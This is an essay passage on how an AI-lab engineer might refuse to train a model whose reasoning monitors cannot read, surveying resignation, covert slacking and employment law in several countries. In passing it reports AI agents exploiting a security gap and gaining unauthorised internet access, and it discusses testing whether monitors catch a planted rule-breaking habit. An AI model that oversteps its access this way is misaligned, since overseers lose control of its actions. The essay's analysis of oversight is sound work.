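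Coxon's resignation reached more people than either. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then four months at Anthropic, working on pre-training, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of data. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving, writing that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had but felt trapped in a race.

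He gave up a great deal of money by leaving. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his to keep. When Anthropic went public in November, most of his former colleagues became multimillionaires, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026). He still held shares in OpenAI, which he called "blood money" at Stanford that month but seemed reluctant to part with. After people mocked him for this, he promised to give everything the shares earned to AI safety organisations, as reported in The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). His sacrifice makes it easier to believe that he is sincere, but it isn't evidence that his forecast is accurate.

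Coxon mostly disclosed what insiders believe, rather than accusing Anthropic of a particular breach. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared it would cut corners later. His post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026). Evan Hubinger then published his own estimate of the risk of extinction, and Samuel Marks, who leads another research team at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned, as Nolan reports. Their statements carried weight because they still worked there, so Coxon's resignation was effective partly because other worried people had stayed.

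On 5 October Coxon appeared at a New York City Council hearing on AI. By then Amodei had also called for a slower pace (news.at, *KI-Experte erneuert Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"*, 2026). It is hard to know how much Coxon contributed to that, because the Hugging Face attack had already alarmed the industry. Others who quit can't count on the same attention. People discussing the case on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, pointed out that newspapers need time to prepare such a story and advised anyone planning to quit to find a journalist first. Novelty probably helped Coxon too, and the tenth such resignation will get less coverage.

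Resigning has the advantage that outsiders can easily verify it, but it would also end the engineer's access to the project and her say in it. If she cares mainly about the looped design, she would be giving up her whole job over one part of it.

### Refusing until dismissed

Around the time Coxon left, a post on LessWrong urged AI staff to refuse harmful work and see whether the company fired them, rather than resign. It argued that a dismissal would hurt executives more than a resignation, because the rest of the team would see them punish a respected colleague for a moral stand, so executives would prefer to negotiate. Meanwhile, the objector keeps her job from going to someone with fewer scruples, and she shows that she is serious by risking it every day.

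Critics on the forum thought this misjudged how companies behave. Managers can leave her with little to do and wait until an ordinary mistake gives them a less embarrassing reason to fire her. The critics also thought staying is harder for outsiders to interpret than leaving, because an employee who stays may say she does no harmful work while slowly persuading herself that her tasks are harmless. The strategy can work in the right conditions. One person reported joining OpenAI committed from the first day to avoiding harmful work, including making models more capable. That person had a relaxed manager and an established reputation, and admitted that the experience was probably unusual.

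The engineer could reasonably refuse in this way if she limited her refusal to work on the looped model. Her manager would know what she would not do, and he could reassign her, argue with her or dismiss her. She would need to define clearly which tasks she refuses, because a repair to shared software might help the looped model along with everything else. She might refuse any task that mainly serves that model and accept the rest.

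The post went further and suggested that people who think the whole company is doing harm should refuse *all* work until it changes course. That is much harder to defend. Such an employee takes a salary for no work to put pressure on her employer, so the objection that she chose the job and can leave applies fully. Giving up her pay would answer part of that objection, but her refusal would then resemble a strike by one person, which has little power because strikes depend on numbers.

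### Quietly doing less

In early 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply the US military on terms that Anthropic had rejected. *OpenAI employees*, a forum post from that week, told the company's staff that they had no obligation to quit, only to "stop doing good work". It suggested overlooking bugs, pretending to review AI-written code, and blaming any failures on people who had recently left.

Several commenters called this dishonest. One thought that every contract includes an unspoken clause that neither side is secretly trying to harm the other, and that an employee reaffirms it each day by letting her colleagues believe they are on the same team. Another said he would never turn against an agreement he had entered in good faith unless he were far more confident that the fate of the world depended on it, because doing so would make everyone else he dealt with wonder whether they were next. Both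 thought an employee who has lost faith in the company can simply leave.

The defenders replied that an employee agrees to do certain work for certain pay, and doesn't promise to advance her employer's interests in every way she can. They compared the proposal to working to rule, when staff do only what their contracts require. They also argued that OpenAI had broken faith first, by recruiting people to a nonprofit meant to benefit humanity and then turning to profit and taking on military work. One critic accepted this as a legitimate point but thought the post should have made it before recommending anything underhand.

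The comparison with working to rule fits some of what the post recommends. An engineer can stop answering messages at midnight or volunteering for extra projects without explaining why. Pretending to review code is different, because reviewing it is part of her paid work and a colleague might rely on her word that she has done it. If OpenAI did break its promises, that may weaken her duty of loyalty and give her a reason to refuse openly or resign, but it doesn't entitle her to deceive a colleague who broke no promise to her.

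The advice is also dangerous for anyone worried about safety. An engineer who deliberately ignores a bug may leave a gap like the one OpenAI's agents used in July. One commenter observed that if only some people slack, the system becomes less safe without becoming slower. Another feared that a weaker OpenAI would let Google DeepMind or xAI win. A third replied that a race takes longer if you remove two of the three fastest runners. That may be true, but openly refusing to work on capabilities would also slow the company, without making code reviews dishonest.

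If the engineer tunes the looped model at half speed without telling anyone, her managers will conclude that the work is difficult or that she isn't very good at it, and they won't learn that she thinks the design is dangerous. If they find out later, they will have a reason to distrust the next person who raises a concern. Even if she were open about it, working at half speed on a model she thinks could kill people would be an odd compromise, and she would do better to refuse the task.

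### Inside or outside

The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* presents Coxon's departure and Hubinger's decision to stay as different responses to the same problem, which is that no company thinks it can stop alone. But they were deciding whether to give up different kinds of work, since Hubinger works on alignment and Coxon worked on making models more capable.

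The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes perhaps the best case for working inside an AI company. He joined Anthropic in late 2025 to help design the character of Claude, its AI model, despite believing that the technology has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. He thinks that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that Anthropic has no adequate plan for building superintelligence. But he argues that even if Anthropic did more harm than good overall, he could still be right to join if his own work there made things better. He also argues that AI companies can do some useful things better than outsiders can, such as setting a good example in how they test for danger, or sharing credible evidence of it.

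A related argument is that a company that cares much less about safety and is in a hurry might have no monitoring at all without a few competent people to do it. In one forum discussion of this scenario, participants imagined ten safety researchers in a company of about 1,000 people. Their guesses about how much of the company's computing power the ten could get for safety work ranged from 0.3% to 3%. The most pessimistic participant still thought 0.3% would be enough for something useful, but doubted that ten people picked at random would have the political skill to get their measures adopted.

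Turner has the strongest evidence for the other side, although his dispute concerned weapons and surveillance rather than extinction. He did nearly everything suggested by people who recommend staying to influence a company from within. He wrote to executives, helped to collect about 250 colleagues' signatures on a petition, and spent his holidays drafting 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules, which he had legal experts review. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told him to get the draft evaluated by two senior policy staff. Turner says they never gave him an assessment. In April Google still signed a contract that allowed "any lawful government purpose". Turner asks when concerned insiders would ever win a binding clause if they couldn't win one on an issue this clear.

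His evidence comes from one company and one contract, and he admits that readers can't check his account of private conversations. He also reports that Google pulled out of a Pentagon drone swarm contest after an internal ethics review, which suggests that objections inside the company sometimes work. Still, employees who stay to influence decisions should be able to name one they have influenced.

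Critics of staying also argue that a company can use even good safety research to reassure regulators and customers while it builds more powerful models, so the researchers lend their reputations to the thing they fear. Working there may also change what they believe. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith takes this risk seriously, and he plans to keep talking to people who disagree with the company and to arrange his finances so that he can afford to leave. A commenter on the essay asked why he would accept shares at all, when an honest judgment that a model is unsafe could cost him a fortune. It's a good question, and a researcher who can afford to decline the shares can answer it by doing so.

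Much of this disagreement depends on the person's job. A pre-training researcher who thinks faster progress is the main danger contributes to it directly, and his resignation removes that contribution, at least until someone replaces him. A researcher who tests monitors may do more good by staying, if managers act on her findings. The engineer falls between them. Her skill at tuning models helps the company build the looped design, but she also thought of the planted-habit test, and perhaps nobody else on the project would ask for it.

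If she refuses the task and stays, she should decide in advance what would make her leave. Carlsmith did this when he joined, saying he would treat losing the freedom to write publicly as a strong reason to go. Turner says a principle is something you commit to beforehand so that you can't talk yourself out of it later. Before 2 November she could write down, for example, that she will resign if the company releases the looped model without running the test. She could also tell a friend outside the company that she has set herself a limit, without describing the design.

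## When the law protects an employee who refuses

Suppose that on 2 November the engineer declines to tune the looped model and offers to do other work, and her employer fires her that afternoon. Even if she was right to refuse, the at-will rule leaves her without a remedy unless some law forbids the dismissal. The laws that might help mostly protect employees whose employer ordered them to break the law or risk their own lives, or whose religion forbids the work. She fits none of these descriptions well, because her employer asked her to do nothing unlawful, she fears mainly for strangers, and her objection is secular.

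### Dr Pierce and the saccharin

The American case closest to hers is the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980). Grace Pierce, a medical doctor, directed a research section at Ortho, a drug company. She had no fixed term and had signed only a secrecy agreement. In the spring of 1975 she was the only doctor on a team developing liquid loperamide, a treatment for diarrhoea in infants, children and elderly people. The formula contained saccharin, a sweetener then suspected of causing cancer. The team agreed at first that the formula was unsuitable for American patients, and a version with less saccharin might have been ready in about three months. Then everyone but Pierce decided to go ahead with the original formula, apparently under pressure from the marketing division.

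Pierce objected in a memo and told her supervisor that continuing would violate the Hippocratic oath as she understood it. He took her off the project and asked her to choose another. At a meeting in June she came to believe that the company was demoting her without cutting her pay, and she resigned the next day. For the appeal, the court assumed that she had lost her job solely because of the dispute.

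The judges used Pierce's case to create a public-policy exception to at-will employment in New Jersey. An employer may not dismiss someone for refusing to do something that would violate a "clear mandate of public policy". Judges can find one in statutes, regulations and court decisions, and sometimes in a professional code, though probably not in a code that serves only the profession's own interests. But Pierce lost, by six votes to one and without a trial.

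The majority pointed out that she had called saccharin controversial, not harmful, and that her lawyer did not plan to prove to a jury that it was dangerous. Ortho also could not test the drug on patients until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the trials, so her research could not yet have hurt anyone, and the oath's general promise to do no harm did not forbid it. Justice Pollock predicted "chaos" if a single doctor's conscience could decide whether a project continued. He accepted that an employee may refuse work she thinks unethical, but said she has no right to keep her job if she does.

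Justice Pashman agreed with the new rule but thought his colleagues had misapplied it. Pierce had never claimed a right to stop the project, and Ortho had carried on by reassigning staff, so a ruling in her favour would not have given any doctor a veto. He listed several codes of research ethics that she should have been allowed to rely on at trial, including the Declaration of Helsinki and the Nuremberg Code. He also did not think the FDA made her objection unnecessary, since the agency might never have learned that a safer formula was possible, and he asked whether she was supposed to wait until the first infant was in front of her.

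Pashman seems right about the veto. The engineer, like Pierce, wants only to be left out, and a colleague can take over her work. She also has a better factual case than Pierce did, because she claims a one-in-ten chance of a fatal loss of control and can show how she reached that estimate. In her example, no agency has to approve the model before release, so her managers can't reassure a court that somebody else will check it.

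But the lack of a regulator also weakens her legal protection. The New Jersey court required a specific expression of public policy, and a legislature that has set up no agency to control a danger has often passed no rule about it either. This exception therefore gives less protection to someone who refuses to add to a hazard when the state regulates it less, although she may be the only check on it. The best defence of the rule is that judges and juries are poorly placed to settle technical disputes. The majority cited an earlier Pennsylvania case, *Geary v. United States Steel Corp.* (1974), in which a salesman warned managers that a new product was dangerous and lost his job. That court thought him unqualified to judge and dismissed his claim, but Pierce lost even though she was highly qualified.

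### What counts as public policy in California

California's highest court recognised a similar claim in *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield Co.* (1980), brought by an employee who said the oil company had fired him for refusing to join an illegal scheme to fix retail prices. The court treated such a dismissal as a tort, a civil wrong separate from breach of contract, so employees can recover more than lost wages, including punitive damages in bad cases.

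In *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co.* (1998) the danger was to the public. Richard Green inspected aircraft parts and told his managers several times that the company was shipping parts that had failed inspection. He later lost his job. The court allowed him to rely on federal aviation safety regulations as well as on statutes. It also held that an employee who had reported a suspected violation needed only a reasonably based suspicion, not proof that the company had broken the law.

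The policy an employee relies on must come from a constitution, a statute or a regulation that carries out a statute. It must be fundamental, and well established when the employer dismisses her. It must also benefit the public and not just the employee, so the engineer's fear for strangers helps her case. But she can't point to a law that her managers told her to break. She might cite the Association for Computing Machinery's professional code instead, but in California that would probably not be enough by itself.

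The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Employment Law* (2015) offers broader protection. Section 5.02 covers an employee who, acting in a reasonable manner, refuses to do something that she reasonably and in good faith believes violates a law or another well-established public policy. It gives a professional code that protects the public as an example of such a policy. Judges often follow restatements but are not bound by them. Even if a court followed this one, the computing association's code does not clearly forbid *training* an opaque model.

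California also forbids employers, under section 1102.5(c) of its Labor Code, to retaliate against an employee for refusing to take part in an activity that would result in a violation of a statute or regulation. In *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), a California appeals court held that the employee must show that the activity really would have been unlawful. The subsection therefore doesn't protect an employee who refuses because of an honest mistake about the law, even a reasonable one, whereas the same section protects people who *report* what they reasonably believe to be a violation. An engineer who suspects that her work is illegal but isn't sure has more protection if she reports it than if she refuses to do it.

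If the subsection covers her refusal, the rules of proof favour her. Once she shows that the refusal contributed to her dismissal, the employer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Since 2024 California law has also presumed retaliation if the dismissal comes within 90 days of the refusal, though the employer can rebut this presumption.

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, may give her the legal duty she needs. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. Suppose her company committed in its framework to test its monitors before training any model whose reasoning the monitors can't read. Following an order to start tuning without the planted-habit test would then violate the framework, and so arguably the statute, and she would have a good claim to protection under section 1102.5(c)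 if she refused. The argument is new, and a court might read the duty to comply more narrowly. Before she refuses, she should read the framework and quote the relevant clause in her memo.

This protection depends on what the company chose to promise. Employees can rely much less on a promise to "take appropriate steps to preserve monitoring" than on a commitment to a particular test.

### Refusing to risk one's own life

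American workers have a federal right to refuse dangerous work, but it is narrow. The regulation, 29 CFR 1977.12, which FindLaw reproduces, starts from the rule that an employer may ordinarily discipline someone for refusing normal tasks because of alleged hazards. Then it makes an exception. Garrahan (2016), in *Clarification of the Work Refusal Standard under 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2)*, instructed investigators at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety agency, to check five conditions:

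1. The employee feared death or serious injury, and a reasonable person would have shared the fear.
2. She refused in good faith.
3. She had no reasonable alternative, such as another task or a safer way of doing the same one.
4. There was too little time to remove the danger through the usual official channels.
5. Where possible, she had asked her employer to correct the danger, and it had not done so.

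The US Supreme Court upheld the regulation in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). At a Whirlpool factory in Ohio, a wire-mesh screen hung below an overhead conveyor to catch falling objects. Maintenance workers had to step onto the screen and its frames, and in June 1974 one of them fell through it and died. Less than two weeks later, a foreman walked on some of the frames and then told two men, Deemer and Cornwell, to do the usual maintenance on an old section. Deemer had telephoned an OSHA official about the screen the day before. Both men thought the work unsafe and refused, and the company made them clock out and lose the last six hours of their shift.

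The statute does not mention a right to refuse. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor and the Supreme Court* (1981), Justice Stewart, writing for a unanimous court, reasoned that the Secretary of Labor could infer one from the statute because Congress had meant to prevent injuries. He added that employers need not pay workers for the time they refuse to work.

Garrahan's memo shows that even OSHA's own investigators often got the fourth condition wrong. In one example, a labourer who said he had never been trained to drive a forklift refused to drive one and lost his job about ten minutes later. OSHA dismissed his complaint because he had not called the agency, without asking whether he had had time to. The agency has also not always been consistent about how urgent the danger must be. OSHA's *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work* tells workers that they must genuinely believe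 an imminent danger exists, while Garrahan told investigators that the risk "need not be 'imminent.'" A worker who has the choice should follow the stricter version.

The regulation doesn't cover the engineer, because it protects an employee who refuses "to expose himself" to a hazardous condition at the workplace. Tuning the model puts her in no more danger than her neighbours, even if it might kill anyone, and refusing to tune it doesn't take her out of danger. She also had weeks to contact an agency, and she offered to do other tasks. The regulation would help a technician whose manager told him to repair a live electrical panel in the company's data centre. California's statute goes slightly further and counts hazards to fellow employees, but only if the work would break a safety rule, and it doesn't cover hazards to the public.

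The memo is still useful to the engineer because it shows that the law treats a complaint and a refusal as separate acts. It describes a labourer who reported that poor protective equipment had infected both his hands, and who later lost his job for insubordination. The law probably did not protect his refusal, but it did protect his repeated complaints. Whistleblower statutes may likewise protect the engineer's own memo even if no law protects her refusal. If her employer dismisses her a week after both, it may have to prove which of them it was punishing.

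### Refusing to endanger other people

British law protects some employees who refuse orders that would endanger other people. Under section 100(1)(e) of the Employment Rights Act 1996, a dismissal is automatically unfair if the main reason was that the employee took appropriate steps to protect "himself or other persons" from a danger they reasonably believed to be serious and imminent. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a chef had refused to cook chicken that he considered a danger to customers. His employer argued that the section did not cover danger to the public, but the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that it did.

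Employees need no minimum period of service to use the section, according to Thompsons' *Harvest Press Limited v McCaffrey [1999] IRLR 778*, which reports that ruling and a companion case. In the companion case, a machine minder feared a colleague on the night shift, and the tribunal held that the danger did not have to come from the workplace as such.

The employer does not have to agree that there was a danger. In *Oudahar v Esporta Group Ltd* (2011), another chef refused to mop behind a fridge because he had seen loose wires there. The appeal tribunal held that if an employee's belief was reasonable and the steps they took were appropriate, the employer's disagreement makes no difference. This rule is much better for the engineer than *Pierce*, where the court counted an honest difference of opinion among professionals against the employee.

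If she worked in London, she would have difficulty showing that the danger was "imminent". Masiak's chicken was about to be served. The engineer fears what the looped model will do after months of tuning and a decision to release it, and a tribunal could well find that too remote. Someone asked to launch the model on release day would have a stronger claim. So would a member of the OpenAI team that saw an agent getting unauthorised internet access in May, if a manager in London had told that person to restart the tests the same evening. The statute also requires the employee's steps to be "appropriate", judged by what she knew and by the facilities and advice available to her. Declining the task and telling the safety team why would probably qualify, but corrupting the model would be very hard to defend.

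Alberta's Occupational Health and Safety Act similarly lets workers refuse work that they believe on reasonable grounds to be an undue hazard to themselves or another person. An undue hazard includes a serious and immediate threat to someone's health and safety, so the engineer would have the same trouble with timing. But if the employer gives the task to another worker, it must tell that worker about the refusal and the reasons for it, so the colleague who takes over the looped model would at least hear why the engineer turned it down.

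### Religious and moral objections in the United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires employers to accommodate sincere religious beliefs, whether or not anyone is in danger, unless doing so would impose an undue hardship. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the statute, extends it to moral or ethical beliefs held "with the strength of traditional religious views", a test it took from the military draft cases *Seeger* and *Welsh*. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Religious Objections at Work Emerge as New Employer Concern* (2026), a belief can qualify even if only one person holds it, and the statute also protects atheists.

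That could help a secular engineer, but the EEOC does not count social, political or economic philosophies as religious. The courts can be stricter. In *Fallon v. Mercy Catholic Medical Center* (2017), a hospital worker refused a flu vaccine because he believed that one should not harm one's own body and that the vaccine might do more harm than good. A federal appeals court held that this was a medical belief, not a religious one. The engineer's objection also combines a principle with a forecast of harm. Her principle about gambling with strangers' lives might count as a moral conviction held like a religious one, but her forecast about this design would not, and her disagreement with her managers is over the forecast.

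An employee who objects on religious grounds has an easier time claiming legal protection. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV warned in an encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, that AI threatens human dignity. Cullen (2026) reported in *Pope's Warning Raises Prospect Of AI, Faith Friction At Work* that lawyers disagree about how much the encyclical will help employees who object to AI. David Walton, who represents employers, saw "no legitimate connection between AI and religion" and expected religious claims against AI to fail. Devjani Mishra, who also represents employers, said her clients were already receiving requests framed in religious terms.

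At least one request for a religious exemption has succeeded. In April 2026, Erin Maus, a software engineer in North Carolina and a Unitarian Universalist, asked her employer to excuse her from using AI, on environmental and ethical grounds that she connected to her faith. The company agreed in May, and she now writes and reviews her code by hand, according to Gizmodo's *The Pope's AI Warning Could Help Workers Seek Religious Exemptions From Using AI*. No court has ruled on the decision, so it sets no precedent. Many AI employees would offer a similar mixture of reasons. Solowey, Steinberg and Evans (2026), in *Flashpoints In Focus*, advise employers to be cautious and treat a request that combines religious and secular reasons as a religious one.

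Employers who dismiss an odd belief too quickly can be held liable. In 2015 a federal jury awarded more than half a million dollars in the case of a coal worker who believed that a hand scanner used to record attendance would give him the mark of the beast. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2017. According to the Independent Tribune's *POPE LEO XIV ADDRESSES AI*, this means that an employer cannot debate whether an employee's theology is accurate. But Solowey and her co-authors point out that there may be no real conflict to accommodate if a request rests on a wrong assumption about how the employer uses AI.

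The other half of the test is hardship to the employer. For decades an employer could refuse an accommodation that would cost it more than a minimal amount. In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), a postal worker would not deliver parcels on Sundays because of his faith. The Supreme Court unanimously held that an employer must instead show "substantial increased costs in relation to the conduct of its particular business".

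Suppose the engineer is a Quaker and persuades her company that her objection is religious. If several colleagues can tune the looped model and she can do other useful work, excusing her would be only a small burden, and after *Groff* the company would struggle to refuse. If nobody else can make the design work, the company might lose the whole project by excusing her. So the law protects her best when her refusal makes the least difference to what the company builds. The scope of her request also matters. Solowey and colleagues suggest asking whether an employee wants to avoid AI herself or to limit its use by others, and Title VII gives her no right to the second. Whittney Barth, who directs a centre for law and religion at Emory University, told Bloomberg Government that an engineer may be harder to accommodate than someone who uses AI only occasionally. An engineer at a frontier AI company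 who objected to all advanced models would be the hardest to accommodate, because she would have almost nothing left to do.

Employees may also draw a line that others think odd. Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness in Indiana, was willing to help make sheet steel that might end up in weapons but not to build tank turrets. He quit when his employer moved him to turrets and had no other work to offer. In *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the state could not deny him unemployment benefits, although a fellow Jehovah's Witness at the plant saw nothing wrong with the work. The Court held that judges should not decide that his line was unreasonable. An engineer who will repair shared software but won't tune the looped model draws the same kind of line. However, Thomas won benefits, not his job, and the Court stressed that his belief was religious rather than a personal philosophical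 choice.

### Philosophical belief in Britain

British equality law protects philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones. The leading case is *Grainger plc v Nicholson* (2009). Tim Nicholson was head of sustainability at Grainger, a property company that made him redundant in 2008. He claimed the real reason was his belief that people are causing catastrophic climate change and have a moral duty to prevent it. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that such a belief could qualify for protection and set out five criteria. The person must genuinely hold the belief, and it must be a belief and not just an opinion based on the present state of information. It must concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour. It must be serious, coherent and important enough, and it must be worthy of respect in a democratic society and compatible with the dignity and rights of others.

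A conviction that humanity should not build AI it cannot control would meet most of these criteria fairly easily. A British employment tribunal held in 2020 that ethical veganism was a protected philosophical belief, whereas a California appeals court held in 2002 that veganism was not a religious creed under the state's discrimination law.

The awkward criterion is the one about opinion, which comes from *McClintock v Department of Constitutional Affairs* (2008). A magistrate asked to be excused from cases that might place children with same-sex couples, saying there wasn't enough evidence about how such children fared. The tribunal held that he had an opinion, which further research might change, and not a philosophical belief. The engineer's offer to accept the result of the planted-habit test makes her view of this design look like an opinion. Nicholson's belief also rested on science,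 but the tribunal did not hold that against him. She would do best to base her claim on the general principle, which no experiment will refute, and to treat her 10% estimate as the reason the principle applies here.

Even a protected belief doesn't guarantee an exemption. Lillian Ladele, a registrar in London, refused for religious reasons to conduct civil partnerships for same-sex couples. The Court of Appeal rejected her claim in 2009 because her council had a legitimate aim in requiring every registrar to serve the whole public. An AI company could similarly argue that it must be able to assign staff to whatever it is building. But its case would be weaker than the council's if an engineer's refusal denied nobody a service and a colleague was free to do the work.

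### The doctors and the drug for nuclear war

German law comes closest to protecting conscience as such. On 24 May 1989 the Federal Labour Court, the country's highest court for employment disputes, ruled in a case about doctors who did research for a pharmaceutical company (2 AZR 285/88). The company was developing a drug to suppress nausea and vomiting. The drug could help cancer patients through treatment, but a company document also discussed its market as a remedy for radiation sickness after a nuclear war. The doctors concluded that armies might use it to keep irradiated soldiers fighting a little longer, which could make a nuclear war look easier to wage. They refused to work on it, and the company dismissed them.

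The company replied that it wanted to treat sick people, and that any anti-nausea drug might have military uses. A lower court had accepted the dismissal, but the Federal Labour Court overturned that decision. The constitution's guarantee of freedom of conscience helps determine whether a German employer has used fair discretion in assigning work. The employer may not assign work that puts an employee in an *avoidable* conflict of conscience. A decision of conscience is a serious moral decision that a person feels bound by and could not act against without real distress. Judges may ask whether the conflict exists but not whether the employee's moral reasoning is sound. The doctors did not need to prove that anyone would give the drug to soldiers.

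Whether the conflict was avoidable depended on other questions: whether the doctors should have expected such work when they took the job, whether the company really needed these particular people to do it, whether it had other work for them, and whether they were likely to refuse repeatedly. The court sent the case back for the lower court to consider the circumstances further. It also held that an employer with no suitable alternative work can still dismiss the objector, on the ground that she cannot do the job. German law treats this as a reason relating to the employee herself, not as misconduct.

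The balance went the other way in a Munich labour court judgment, ArbG München's *Verpflichtung eines Arbeitnehmers zum Fahren einer "Bundeswehrtram"* (2026), about a tram painted in camouflage colours with a recruiting slogan for the German army. The driver, whom the state had recognised as a conscientious objector in 1993, had warned the company months in advance that he could not drive it in good conscience. When he was rostered to drive it in May 2025, he radioed the dispatcher. The company swapped the tram at the end of the line and later reprimanded him.

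The judges believed him but held that he must drive the tram. They thought that carrying an advertisement was only marginal to a pacifist's conscience, unlike having to shoot at people, which is central to it. He had also had to drive the tram only once in a year and three quarters. Rearranging the roster for him would have been a small burden, but the court reasoned that equal treatment would then oblige the company to do the same for all of its roughly 5,000 staff. That reasoning is doubtful, since only three drivers had objected. An appeal was pending when the decision was published.

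The engineer's case would be much closer to the doctors' than to the driver's, because she would be doing the work she objects to, every day for weeks, rather than carrying an advertisement for it. Her company has other tasks for her and other people who can tune the model. Her employer would argue that anyone who joins a frontier AI company should expect to train powerful models, but this is less convincing if its models had readable reasoning when she signed her contract. A German court would probably hold that she did not have to follow the order, and it would not need to decide whether her 10% or a colleague's 0.1% is more accurate. She would have to explain clearly which tasks she cannot do, and why. ArbG München placed that burden on the driver, and was persuaded partly because he had raised the conflict early and asked for a solution.

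German judges can require this little evidence because they protect little beyond the employee's own refusal. The doctors' employer remained free to give the research to someone else, and the engineer's employer would be free to reassign the work too.

The table compares the routes for someone who refuses alone. Labour law gives separate rights to employees who act together.

| Route | Whose danger counts | Belief required | Usual remedy |
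|---|---|---|---|
| Public-policy exception (New Jersey, California) | The public's, if a clear law or policy protects it | In California, a reasonable suspicion is enough for reports; for refusals, the safest case is an order that really was unlawful | Damages, sometimes punitive |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5(c) | Anyone's or no one's, if the act is unlawful | The activity would in fact break a statute or regulation | Lost pay, damages and a civil penalty |
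| US right to refuse dangerous work | The employee's own | Reasonable fear of death or serious injury, with no time for official channels | Reinstatement and back pay, if the Labor Department sues |
| Britain, section 100(1)(e) | Anyone's, including the public's | Reasonable belief in a serious and imminent danger | Compensation without an upper limit; occasionally reinstatement |
| Alberta's safety statute | Anyone's | Reasonable grounds to believe in an undue hazard | Reinstatement and lost pay |
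| Title VII | No danger needed | Sincere religious belief, or a moral one held like it | Accommodation; after a dismissal, back pay and capped damages |
| British equality law | No danger needed | A belief that meets the *Grainger* criteria | Compensation without an upper limit |
| German law on orders and conscience | No danger needed | A real and serious conflict of conscience | The order does not bind her, and she keeps her job if there is other work |

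## Refusing together

If colleagues refuse with the engineer, the company has fewer people who might take over her work. On her earlier figures, refusing lowers the risk of disaster only if the chance that someone else takes over is below about 86%. Suppose that five colleagues could also tune the looped model and that each, independently, has a 40% chance of agreeing to do it. If she refuses alone on 2 November, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.6^5, or 92%, and her refusal raises the risk by about half a percentage point. If two of the five refuse with her, the chance that at least one of the other three agrees is 78%, and together they lower the risk by about half a percentage point.

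The three engineers also come closer to deciding whether the project happens at all, so they need better evidence, just as an irreplaceable researcher does.

### Is agreement evidence?

How much more convincing three engineers who agree are than one depends on whether they checked separately. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that the company's monitors would miss a rule-breaking habit in the looped model. Suppose also that an engineer who investigates would accept this claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Each independent verdict in favour then multiplies the odds by four, so three of them raise the outsider's 10% to 88%. If the three engineers all read the same evaluation and repeated its result, their agreement counts as one verdict and raises the figure only to 31%.

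AI staff may often be closer to the second case. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) surveyed six years of campaigns and credited their successes to scarce talent and "a coherent shared culture". A shared culture makes it easier for people to organise, but it also makes them more likely to make the same mistake. The people who refuse are also not a random sample of those who saw the evidence. If 30 people read the engineer's memo and two joined her, the other 28 people's decisions not to join are evidence too, although some may have agreed and been afraid to say so. A colleague who joins out of friendship gives the group more power but no further evidence that it is right.

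The three can make their agreement stronger evidence by dividing the work. In the planted-habit test, for instance, the one who counts what the monitors catch could do so without knowing which models have the habit. They could also ask a colleague who doubts them to look for flaws in the test.

### What section 7 protects

Employees who act together can turn to a different federal law. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives American employees the right to engage in "concerted activities" for collective bargaining or "other mutual aid or protection". They don't need a union, and at-will employees have the right too. Two people are enough, and one can be if she is trying to start group action or is bringing a shared complaint to management. If an employer fires someone for protected activity, the National Labor Relations Board can order it to take her back and pay her lost wages.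 But the Columbia law professor Andrias says in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* that, in practice, employers can delay for months or years and the penalties are so weak they barely exist.

The Act excludes supervisors. A supervisor is anyone with authority to hire, dismiss, promote, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees, or to recommend such steps effectively, if she has to use independent judgment in doing so. The Supreme Court has also excluded managers who make company policy. The engineer is probably an employee, since the Act covers professionals, but the team lead who hands out the tasks may not be. The company could then fire the lead for joining a refusal when it could not fire the others. (An engineer who directs a hundred AI agents shouldn't become a supervisor that way, because the definition refers to directing *employees*.)

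The protection can be generous. In 1959, seven machinists at a non-union plant in Baltimore walked out because the furnace had broken and their shop was too cold, and the company fired them for leaving without permission. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court held that section 7 protected the walkout, although the men had made no specific demand before they left. It also held that whether the walkout was reasonable was irrelevant to whether the men had a labour dispute. On this point, the American legal standard is easier for a group to meet than for most people who refuse alone.

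But the machinists stopped all their work. When employees refuse some tasks and carry on with others for pay, the Board and the courts generally call it a partial strike, which section 7 does not protect. In *NLRB v. Montgomery Ward* (1946), staff at a mail-order company did their usual work but would not process orders from a plant where other employees were on strike. An appeals court held that they could strike, but could not stay on the payroll and choose their tasks. Declining one task and offering to do everything else is the easiest refusal to defend morally, but if the three engineers do it as a group, they probably lose the protection they would have had by walking out without pay.

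Full strikers take a different risk, because an employer may permanently replace people who strike for better terms, as the Supreme Court accepted in 1938. The employer may not dismiss them for striking, and must generally offer them suitable vacancies that come up later.

### Whether a training run is a working condition

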